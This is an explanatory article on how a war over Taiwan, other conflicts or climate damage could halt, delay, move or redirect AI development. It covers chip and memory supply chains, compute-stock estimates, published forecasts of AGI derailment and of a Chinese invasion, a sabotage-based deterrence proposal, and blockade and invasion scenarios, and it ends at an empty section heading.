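# How war or climate damage could halt or redirect AI development, and how to weigh AI against climate technology

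## What AI development depends on, and what could stop or divert it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. The most capable systems today are large models. Developers train them by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its output fits a huge set of examples. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips, and running the finished model for users takes more. AI therefore depends on factories, power plants, lenders and a workforce that took decades to form. War can destroy some of these or cut them off from one another. Heat, drought, floods and the cost of repairs can strain them. War or climate damage could also lead governments and companies to put the same money and talent into something else, including technology for dealing with climate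 change.

By late 2026 AI has become one of the largest investment programmes in the world. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Demand has grown fastest for models that write code and for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic, a leading developer, went from $9 billion to $30 billion in annualised revenue in the first three months of the year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors, told investors on its third-quarter earnings call that its revenue would grow by about 44% in 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the call.

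### From chip design to data centre

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Making the chips that supply it takes several steps, usually in several countries, so unfinished chips often cross borders. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes the steps in order. One company designs the chip, and others produce wafers, thin discs of silicon. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds transistors onto each wafer. The wafer is then cut into chips, which are tested and packaged so they can connect to other parts.

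Nvidia and other US companies design nearly all of the most powerful AI processors (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*). Companies headquartered in the United States took 53.4% of all chip sales in 2025 (LaRocca, 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*). But the US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Designers such as Nvidia hire foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs.

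TSMC has no close rival among the foundries. It took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

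AI processors are mostly leading-edge chips, which need the most advanced production process available, and production of these chips is even more concentrated. The US International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chipmaking at more than 90%. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, gives the same figure for TSMC alone. Taiwan's share depends on which chips are counted. An older TrendForce count, reported by van Gerven in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, gave Taiwan 68% of capacity for the 16-nanometre generation onward, 80% for processes that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only about 46% for all foundry capacity. The 90% figure is closer for AI processors because they are made with the newest processes.

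Advanced chip production is slowly spreading beyond Taiwan. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona, where its second fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future, because the industry's suppliers and skilled workers cluster there. TSMC also plans to keep building mostly in Taiwan, with 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging there and five or six abroad over the next few years, 张 reports.

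A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron took 18% (the figures are rounded), according to Counterpoint Research data reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated its third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein derived both numbers from export statistics for the South Korean provinces where the two companies produce or package the memory, so production remains concentrated in South Korea whichever company leads. HBM is already in short supply, which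 leaves no spare output to make up for a lost plant. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects the shortage to last at least through the end of 2027.

Other countries depend on Taiwan as much for packaging AI chips as for fabricating them, though packaging gets less attention. Packaging joins a chip's processor and memory in a single unit. TSMC's chief executive said on the October call that he knew of no other company mass-producing packages five times the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that even chips made at TSMC's Arizona fab had to go to Taiwan for packaging before American customers could receive them.

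Finished chips go into data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These companies also run sites abroad, so ownership doesn't reliably show where the compute is. The IEA notes that data centres in conflict zones have already become targets.

All of these buildings need electricity. Data centres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA projects 950 in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. AI accounts for only part of that. The IEA's earlier *Energy demand from AI* projected that servers with AI-type chips would make up almost half of the growth to 2030. The strain is more local than global. In the United States, data centres accounted for around half of the increase in electricity use in 2025, according to the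 IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Grid connections there are so slow that some developers are building their own gas-fired plants, but orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and turbines are now scarce too.

Capital comes largely from the same American companies. The biggest technology firms invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. The companies cannot cover this from their own funds, so the pace of building now depends on the willingness of lenders and investors to finance it. Chip foundries also invest heavily, putting about 34% of their revenue into plant and equipment in 2025, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026*. This helps explain why so few firms attempt chipmaking.

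AI development also depends on skilled people. China is short of chips but has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. The United States has the chips but has struggled to find people who can equip a chip factory. TSMC delayed mass production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because too few workers there could install the equipment. The Congressional Research Service reports that local building unions objected when TSMC tried to bring workers from Taiwan, and that the two sides didn't settle until December 2023.

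These inputs cannot replace one another. A processor is useless for AI without both memory and power. The scarcest input therefore limits yearly output, so losing South Korea's memory plants would eliminate most of the supply of new AI processors even if every fab in Taiwan kept working.

### The chips already running

The compute stock is all the AI chips in working order at a given time. Production is the new chips that makers add each year. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100 processor, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. By the end of 2025, makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that some 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If total sales grow two- to threefold in 2026, as Epoch AI expected,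 they would reach 40 to 60 million by the end of that year.

The stock tripled in 2025, and a little algebra shows what that implies. Let K be the stock at the start of a year, N the new chips and d the fraction that fail or go out of use. A year later the stock is

(1 − d)K + N.

If d is small, a tripling means that N is about twice K, so roughly two thirds of all AI compute at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If every fab shut, N would be zero and the stock would become (1 − d)K, a little smaller than before. A shock to chip supply would therefore cut growth in compute first, while the existing chips kept training and running models.

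Even that would take some time to show, because by the estimates above, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents were somewhere between the seller and a working data centre at the end of 2025. The running stock could have kept growing for a quarter or two with no new chips. Leading developers with enough money could also outbid others for some of the chips already running. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the running compute at that point, and the five best-equipped developers used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing what appears in a social media feed. Epoch AI also observes that if chip purchases slowed, companies could still research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

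A crisis that stopped compute from growing for several years would still probably make AI progress much slower. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI calls the growth of compute the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. The size of the slowdown would depend on what share of production the crisis removed, and for how long.

A blockade of Taiwan would limit growth in the number of AI chips, whereas a grid failure or a missile strike on a data centre would disable chips already in use. Epoch AI calculated that when the stock stood at 15 million H100-equivalents, the chips alone would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Without that power, they would stop immediately.

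### Halt, delay, move, redirection

A shock could lead to four outcomes, and more than one can follow from the same event.

- A halt means that nobody anywhere is developing better AI. It would take the loss of most of the stock as well as of production, for example through a war that wrecked the power grids of North America, Europe and East Asia together. Nothing of the kind has happened.
- A delay means that the same progress comes later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had to postpone the release of a model in 2025 because it lacked compute, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report.
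- A move means that the work carries on in another place. TSMC's fabs in Arizona are an example, since the US government pressed for them out of worry about Taiwan.
- Redirection means that money, people or compute shift from one research aim to another. A government at war might take over data centres for battlefield simulations, a use of AI that China's army is already working on. After a run of deadly heatwaves it might instead pay the same engineers to work on power grids.

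A delay of years caused by an outside event is also called derailment. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the word for wars, pandemics and depressions that would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from arriving by 2043. They defined AGI as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They put the chance of a severe depression within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance that it would delay AGI past 2043 at 50%, which gives a 5% risk of derailment. AGI that arrived in 2050 would count as derailed, so the 5% is not the chance that it never arrives.

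### Climate technology and the condition for a trade-off

Climate technology cuts greenhouse gas emissions, removes those gases from the air or limits the harm from a warmer climate. Examples include wind turbines, machines that filter carbon dioxide out of the air, and flood barriers. Research and deployment need different resources, and a country can have plenty for one but far too little for the other. Finding a better battery chemistry takes scientists, laboratories and investors who can wait for returns, while making and installing batteries that already work takes factories, electricians, grid connections and usually much more capital.

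AI and climate technology compete only where both need the same scarce resource. Leading-edge AI processors are mostly not such a resource, because a solar farm does not need them. Transformers and grid connections are, and a new data centre and a new wind farm may wait in the same queue. A machine-learning engineer could work in either field, but most battery chemists could not train a large model. Money can in principle go anywhere, but an investor who turns down a data centre may well buy something unrelated to the climate.

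Demand can also ease scarcity over time. Data centres buy batteries to smooth sudden swings in their power use, and the IEA thinks they could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. One operator recently signed a deal for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record. Orders like that may leave fewer batteries for other buyers this year, but also help pay for factories that make batteries cheaper later.

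### What each kind of evidence can answer

Forecasters estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan, but their estimates are little help in working out how it would affect AI. To study that, modellers start from figures for the existing stock of chips and for chip production, then calculate how much more slowly the stock would grow if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. They have to assume how companies would react. They can check those assumptions against the 2026 attacks on data centres, though these were far smaller in scale than a war over Taiwan would be. Historians can trace how earlier wars affected research over decades, including research that armies paid for and civilians later used.

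Hazard maps show which plants could be hit by a flood, drought or storm. Engineers call this exposure, which is different from an estimate of loss. Economists estimate what warming costs whole economies and study whether researchers change subject when prices or budgets change. Funding data can show whether money for climate technology fell while money for AI rose, but these trends alone can't establish whether one caused the other. Whether a shift from AI to climate technology would be good depends on what an additional dollar or worker would achieve in each field, and on an ethical judgment about how much weight to give people not yet born.

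## Forecasts of war and arguments about war over AI

The 5% risk that a depression derails AI is one of ten estimates that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, had launched a contest on the chance of AGI by 2043, and its judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered with an estimate of 0.4%. AI progress has since weakened much of the basis for that figure, but their work on war is still worth examining closely because they showed where each number came from.

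### The 2023 estimate

Five of the ten steps are technical. Developers must find the algorithms (60%), get AI to learn faster than people (40%), bring the cost of running AI that does one person's work below $25 an hour (16%), build cheap and capable robots (60%), and hugely expand the output of chips and power (46%). The other five steps are to avoid derailment by regulation (70%), a delay that AI itself causes (90%), war (70%), pandemic (90%) and economic depression (95%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The technical probabilities multiply to about 1.1% and the others to about 38%, and multiplying those two results gives the 0.4%.

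For war, pandemic and depression alone, the sum is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60.

That leaves a 40% chance that at least one of the three pushes AGI past the deadline, and war accounts for most of it.

The 70% for war comes from two guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond 2042 at 75%, so the risk of derailment is 30%. Neither author is an expert on war, as they say themselves, and they leaned on other people's forecasts:

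- In 2021 six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 14% for a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the risk stays the same every year, that becomes 36% over fifteen years.
- Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, had a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2035 at 40% in May 2023. It had a war between great powers by 2043 at 45% in October 2022.
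- Small minorities in three polls of international relations experts (6%, 11% and 7%) predicted military conflict over Taiwan within a year. Reading those shares as probabilities gives 71% over fifteen years, though a share of experts is not really a probability.

Forecasters in a tournament on catastrophic risks put the chance of a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%. This is consistent with the 45% for a great-power war, which could be far smaller. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a world war, and arrived at 40% overall because they thought AI progress would make war more likely.

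The 75% estimate rests mostly on how fragile chip plants are. A plant that China captured undamaged would still need foreign chemicals, spare parts, software and engineers. Its staff might refuse to work, or one side might sabotage it. The remaining 25% covers limited fighting and wars that break out when AGI is almost finished.

They put the risk of derailment at 5% from natural pandemics and another 5% from engineered ones. They cited a yearly risk of about 1% for an outbreak as bad as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over twenty years, but expected that vaccines or good timing would often allow the deadline to be met anyway. On economic depressions, they noted that US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the 1930s and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

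For a deadline of 2100, the same authors raised the three numbers to 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 0.84. The later deadline leaves decades for recovery, so the world can still build AGI in time after a terrible war.

### What AI progress has done to the other steps

The technical steps have held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the human brain as their best guide to the computing power AGI would need, and estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵. By that measure, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could have matched between 20 and 200 people. Yet a few months later, customers were paying Anthropic alone at a rate of $30 billion a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow that their estimate could be up to 10,000 times too high or too low. The evidence now suggests that the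 computing power needed is well toward the low end of that range, at least for work that people do at a computer.

Cheaper AGI would also need fewer chips, so the fifth step becomes easier along with the third. This progress helps least with the robotics step, and the contest's definition of AGI covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work.

Setting the first three steps to 100% raises the total from 0.4% to about 10%. Setting all five technical steps to 100% raises it to 38%, and the derailment steps are then the only remaining obstacles to AGI by 2043. So faster AI progress makes the war estimate matter more to the total.

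Expecting AGI sooner should also lower the war estimate, because there is less time for a war to come first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to cut the derailment odds substantially. If a 40% risk is spread evenly over twenty years, the risk over five years is about 12%, and multiplying that by their 75% gives 9%. Even 9% is probably too high as a chance of missing 2043. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2031, a war would have to delay it by twelve years to count as derailment, so a five-year delay wouldn't count even though it would matter a great deal.

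### Disputes over the sum

Readers soon objected that wars, pandemics and depressions cause one another, as when the First World War helped bring on the Depression, which helped bring on the Second World War. The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and slumps of the past century look fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others had not happened. The dispute matters little for the total. If the three derailments never overlapped, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 55%. If every derailing pandemic and depression came in a world that war had already derailed, it would be 70%. The authors' estimate of 60% is between those limits.

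Timing is a harder problem. By the authors' numbers, the technical steps have only about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, so in the rare cases where they are complete, they were probably completed shortly before then. That leaves few years in which a war could interrupt finished AGI. The authors answered that they were assuming AGI would have arrived by 2043 if no disaster had struck, so the disaster can come at any point before then. But some of their reasons for expecting more wars and engineered pandemics assume that very advanced AI already exists, so those reasons can't explain a war in 2027 if nobody has built AGI by then.

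Another objection is that the enormous expansion of chipmaking supposed in the fifth step might end the industry's dependence on Taiwan. The authors conceded that they may have tied their war estimate too closely to where chips are made now. So far, however, the expansion has not shifted away from Taiwan, since TSMC still plans to build mostly there. The objection may hold for the late 2030s, but it gives little reason to lower the estimate for the next few years.

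War might also speed AI up. A government that fears losing could pour money into AI and drop the rules that slow it down. The original sum has no place for this, because each of its ten steps can only lower the total. One commenter therefore added three events that could put AGI back on schedule: an international race like the space race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. Give each a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is

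1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

About 99% of worlds are not on track for AGI by 2043 in the original estimate, and 14% of those are now rescued. About 1% are on track, and 38% of those avoid derailment:

0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14.

The total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% for each event, it would be about 3%. One author accepted that counting such events gives much higher numbers.

The recalculation has a weakness too, because it assumes that once a race or a boom has put AGI back on track, no war, pandemic or regulation can derail it again. If AGI in those scenarios has the same 38% odds of avoiding derailment as in the others, the total is closer to 6%. The commenter also admitted that putting AGI back on track may be harder than derailing it, since a world that is on track is probably only just on track, while one that is off track may be decades behind. Still, 6% is fifteen times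 0.4%. An estimate that counts only the events that set AGI back will be too low, and a war could either delay AGI or speed it up.

### A war over Taiwan for other reasons

The 2025 essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could well start before AGI arrives, and for reasons unrelated to AI. China has built special landing barges and practised landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may see the next few years as a chance to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country against the United States. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the essay appeared, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Much writing about AI and war assumes instead that such a war would be fought over AI.

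The essay took its odds of an invasion from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money. They were 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay's author thought the first figure a bit high and had bet against it, but argued that AI forecasts leave out such a war altogether, even though odds that large could change the forecasts, since they cover the period in which many forecasters expected AGI. In one prominent scenario, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

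Since then the case for "war first" has weakened for two reasons. AI has moved quickly, and according to the essay itself, anyone who expects superhuman AI before 2030 should give the argument less weight. The expected date of a war has also moved later. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 October, cites two current US officials, one former official and another person familiar with US thinking. They consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has reduced a seven-member military commission to two active members, including Xi, and has set back the armed forces' preparations. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. The same people expect the danger to grow if the ruling party wins a fourth term.

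The year 2027 was a target for military readiness, and analysts never took it as the date of an attack. Liu (2026) goes further in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, arguing that the countdown to 2027 causes needless panic. The officials do support the essay on motive, because they attribute Beijing's timing to purges, elections and the lessons of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and don't mention AI.

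### The latest odds and what they count

Newer odds are lower for 2027 and only a little lower for 2030. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* shows prices from Polymarket, where people bet real money. A bet there that pays $1 if China invades by that date cost 13 cents on 29 July 2026, before the Reuters report. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* had fallen to 32% by May 2026. That market copies its result from a Metaculus question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). In March 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of such an invasion by 2035, down from 40% two years earlier.

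| Event | Deadline | Odds | Date of odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs | End of 2027 | 13% | July 2026 | Orrery |
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | casens |
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2030 | 32% | May 2026 | Manifold |
| Full-scale invasion | Start of 2035 | 34% | March 2025 | Metaculus |
| Full-scale blockade | Start of 2030 | 40% | November 2025 | A related question on the page by casens |
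| Full-scale blockade | Start of 2035 | 70% | November 2025 | The same related question |

If there is no invasion in 2027, the Polymarket and Manifold figures together imply about a 22% chance of one in 2028 or 2029. This estimate is rough because the two sites have different rules and bettors, but it fits the officials' view that the danger lies after 2027.

Few of these events match the one that matters for AI, the loss of Taiwan's chips. On Polymarket, a Chinese landing on Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands just off mainland China, would count as an invasion even if every fab on Taiwan's main island kept running. Seizing an uninhabited island would not count, nor would a blockade that stopped chip exports without a landing, though the blockade could cut off AI developers just as thoroughly. Another Manifold market, *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?*, which stood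 at 20% in July 2025, resolves to "No" after a limited conflict that does not set off a major war.

That makes the blockade odds the most relevant in the table, and they are also the highest. But they are less well supported, because only 90 people had answered the blockade question, compared with 886 for the invasion question. A blockade might also be short. The essay on Taiwan war timelines suggests that China might blockade the island or take a few outlying islands to extract concessions, and that the United States could then loosen its export controls as part of a settlement. China might then end up with more chips than before.

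Prices on a real-money exchange also depend on more than traders' beliefs. Someone certain in July 2026 that China would not invade could pay 87 cents and collect a dollar after the end of 2027. At the 5% interest rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023, a dollar 17 months away is worth about 93 cents. If the exchange paid no interest on the stake, the price of a bet on an invasion might settle near 7 cents even if nobody expected one. So as much as half of the 13% could reflect the cost of tying up money. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that low prices are easy to manipulate. At a price of 5 cents, others must spend $19 to offset each dollar a manipulator spends. Trading on the Polymarket question totaled only about $16,000 in the day before Orrery recorded the price.

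### How far to trust a forecast of a rare war

Forecasters judged Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine likely before it happened. According to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*, Metaculus gave a 65% chance of Russia invading new territory in Ukraine in 2022, and the plain median of its users was 79%. International relations experts also leaned toward expecting an invasion, by three to one, that January. But by then Russian troops were massed at the border. Predicting a war a few weeks ahead takes different skills from estimating the chance of one by 2035, so this success is weak evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts.

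Long-range forecasts of rare wars are very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a war over Taiwan a 2.5% chance each year and another gives it 5%. The first forecast implies a 78% chance of ten years of peace, and the second implies a 60% chance. If those ten years pass peacefully, both forecasters can fairly say they expected peace, and the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.3. Yet their twenty-year risks, about 40% and 64%, would call for quite different plans.

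The historical record fits just as wide a range of estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count 44 years of unofficial ceasefire between China and Taiwan up to 2023. If the yearly risk was constant, that record rules out only risks above about 6.6% a year at the usual 95% standard. A twenty-year risk of almost zero and one of 70% would both be consistent with it. And the risk has surely not been constant, since China's armed forces are far stronger than they were in 1979. Forecasts of a world war have the same problem. The absence of direct war between great powers since 1945 could mean that nuclear weapons and trade have made such wars much rarer, or that large wars were always rare and the world has been lucky.

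The odds are good enough to show that a war over Taiwan in the next decade is too likely to leave out of a forecast of AI, but not precise enough to distinguish a 15% chance from a 40% one. Changes in the forecast for a single question are somewhat more useful than its level, because the wording and the crowd stay roughly the same. On Metaculus, the forecast for an invasion by 2035 fell from 40% to 34%, which suggests modestly less worry, partly because two of those years had passed without a war.

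### Whether AI progress makes war more likely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AGI would frighten the countries that don't have it. If an American company were about to automate most work, the US government could tax the company, share out the gains or take it over, but the Russian and Chinese governments could not. They would face losing export markets and perhaps their military standing, and they might think they had little time to act. Better AI would also give armies new capabilities and might upset the balance between them.

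The argument raises their estimate less than their wording suggests. A 30% chance of war over Taiwan and a 10% chance of world war give a 30% to 40% chance of at least one, depending on how much they overlap, or 37% if they are independent. Their final estimate was 40%, so AI added at most ten percentage points.

Attacking Taiwan would be an odd way for China to catch up in AI. China and the United States both rely on chips from the island, and according to the essay on Taiwan war timelines, a war would probably cut off everyone's supply. Even if China took TSMC's fabs, it probably couldn't win the cooperation of the company's engineers, according to the same essay. American companies would keep most of the chips already running, and the United States would still have TSMC's plants in Arizona and whatever Intel can make. So a war might preserve the American lead for some years. That could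 still appeal to a government that expected to fall further behind otherwise, especially if it believed its own chip industry would grow faster once both sides had lost Taiwan.

A war that starts for other reasons could turn into one about AI. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, the result, according to the essay, would probably be attacks on chip plants and data centres, secret state projects, and little room for safety research or agreements. Each side might disable the other's chip plants until nobody was making advanced chips. Such a war would be very bad for safety in the short run, though enough sabotage on both sides could delay AGI considerably.

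### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could give one state lasting dominance over the others. Or the state could lose control of it. Rivals have reason to fear both.
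2. Once a state has superintelligence, it may be too late to resist. Rivals therefore want to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means, because advanced AI depends on large, costly facilities. The options rise in severity from spying through covert sabotage to open attack.
4. Every government can work this out. A state that expects rivals to wreck its bid for dominance has little reason to make one.

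Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already in roughly this situation, and want to make it more stable. They propose that states tell one another which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, keep data centres away from cities, and open AI projects to some inspection so that a rival doesn't attack out of mistaken fear.

A little algebra shows what the fourth step needs. Let G be what a state gains if its bid succeeds, C what it loses if rivals stop the bid, and s the chance that they stop it. The state holds back only if

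sC > (1 − s)G.

The rivals must notice the project in time and then succeed in disabling it, so s is the product of two chances. If they have a 50% chance of noticing and a 60% chance of succeeding, s is 0.3, and the loss would have to be more than twice the gain to deter anyone. Because the argument assumes that the gain is enormous, deterrence works only if s is close to 1.

The threat to attack a rival's AI project looks weakest on detection. Satellites can show a big data centre but not what its chips are computing. Since the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, a lot of other hardware could in principle switch to a secret project without any new construction. A breakthrough in algorithms would be even harder to notice. There is also no unmistakable event to watch for, as there is with a nuclear attack, because each training run looks much like the last. A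 government may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. Inspections would help, but rivals who trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need of the threat.

The threat could also lead to escalation. It is believable only if carrying it out seems better to the rival than letting the project go on. An open attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and nobody knows how far the retaliation would go. Supporters can answer that states would start with quieter steps, and that the Cold War powers tolerated a great deal of spying and covert action without going to war. That is true, but quieter steps are less likely to stop a project that a government considers vital. Leaders who expect sabotage also have a reason to hurry or to hide their work, which would leave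 everyone with less warning.

Dispersed data centres add to both problems. The big American owners of AI compute hold it at many sites, some abroad. Developers can divide some work between sites, and they can copy a finished model to other computers, so destroying the building where they trained it would not remove it. To be sure of stopping a programme, an attacker would have to disable many sites at once, which would look like the start of a full war. The 2026 attacks on data centres showed that armed forces can reach such buildings, but hitting a few would fall far short of stopping a great power's AI programme.

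The proposal is most plausible for one very large training run that needs most of a country's best chips in one place. Even then, sabotage would only cause a delay, perhaps of months or a few years, and the two sides would have to reach an agreement in that time.

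## Models of a Taiwan chip cutoff

A crisis over Taiwan would mostly cut off new AI chips, and the number lost would depend on what happened to TSMC's fabs. China could idle the fabs by blockading the island, capture them in working order, or wreck them in the fighting. The crisis could delay AI by a few weeks to several years.

A fab needs foreign materials, software, skilled engineers and steady power. Even if it has all of these, warships or export bans can keep its chips from reaching AI developers abroad.

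### A blockade

A full blockade would stop chip exports on the first day. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a year-long blockade and expects global chip inventories to run out within weeks.

The power supply is the best-known weak point. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, and gas generates close to half of its electricity. Reported estimates of the gas reserve range from about 7 to 11 days of use. The government has responded to warnings by saying that the legal minimum will rise to 14 days in 2027, that Taiwan is buying gas from more countries, and that coal plants could cover part of a shortfall. These measures would not be enough for a blockade of several months, although the government could ration power and give the fabs priority.

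In a full blockade, chip exports would stop while Taiwan's natural gas tanks were still full. The gas reserve would affect how long Taiwan could hold out and whether the fabs kept running or had to shut down and restart, but not when foreign customers stopped getting chips. The reserve could matter more in a partial blockade, where China might only insist on inspecting cargo. Chips are light enough to leave by air, but gas arrives on tankers that China could hold offshore, so the fabs could lose power before they lost their customers. Imported chemicals and gases would also run short, and the 2026 war in Iran had already disrupted supplies of helium and natural gas.

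A short blockade would have little effect on AI. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a study of the consequences of a conflict for China, includes a scenario lasting several weeks in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports and American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. AI developers could probably get through those weeks by installing the millions of chips already delivered.

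After a longer blockade, how soon exports resumed would depend mostly on whether the fabs had kept working. If they had, they could ship their backlog as soon as the blockade lifted. If they had stood idle for lack of materials, Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months.

### An invasion that leaves the fabs intact

China would have trouble running the fabs even if it captured them undamaged. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow up the fabs to keep China from using them, since the threat probably wouldn't deter an invasion and carrying it out would ruin the island's main industry. They find quiet sabotage more credible. Engineers could tamper with photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, or contaminate the mirrors and lasers in the machines that print the finest circuits. Individual engineers might do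 this whatever the government decided.

Those machines come from the Dutch company ASML and need constant attention. ASML is already barred from selling its most advanced models to China. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that suppliers could stop a fab by remotely disabling its tools' software. Bloomberg Economics expects that China would launch missile strikes and also disable infrastructure through cyberattacks or by cutting undersea cables, which could leave the fabs without power and other utilities.

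Staff may be the hardest part to replace. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to evacuate, but a smaller group has much of the know-how. Japan or South Korea could take those people in if Taiwan held out long enough to evacuate them. But engineers from Chinese firms such as SMIC might be able to do some of the evacuees' work, and the evacuees might never return, which would slow recovery even if Taiwan won.

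Yadav and Reason also think sanctions, including export bans, are likely after an invasion, but they doubt that governments would keep them up, given the cost to everyone. If they are right, captured fabs might produce almost nothing for a year or two and then slowly recover under Chinese control. Other countries would be short of chips throughout.

China might also try to get the fabs without landing troops. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese pressure on sea and air traffic cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. A buyer with Chinese state credit then offers to take 51% of the company, a stake worth about $153 billion at that price. China would be most likely to gain chips in this case, because the engineers, power supply and machines would still be there. But Taiwan's government would have to accept the deal, and foreign suppliers would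 have to keep serving a company that China controls.

### An invasion that destroys the fabs

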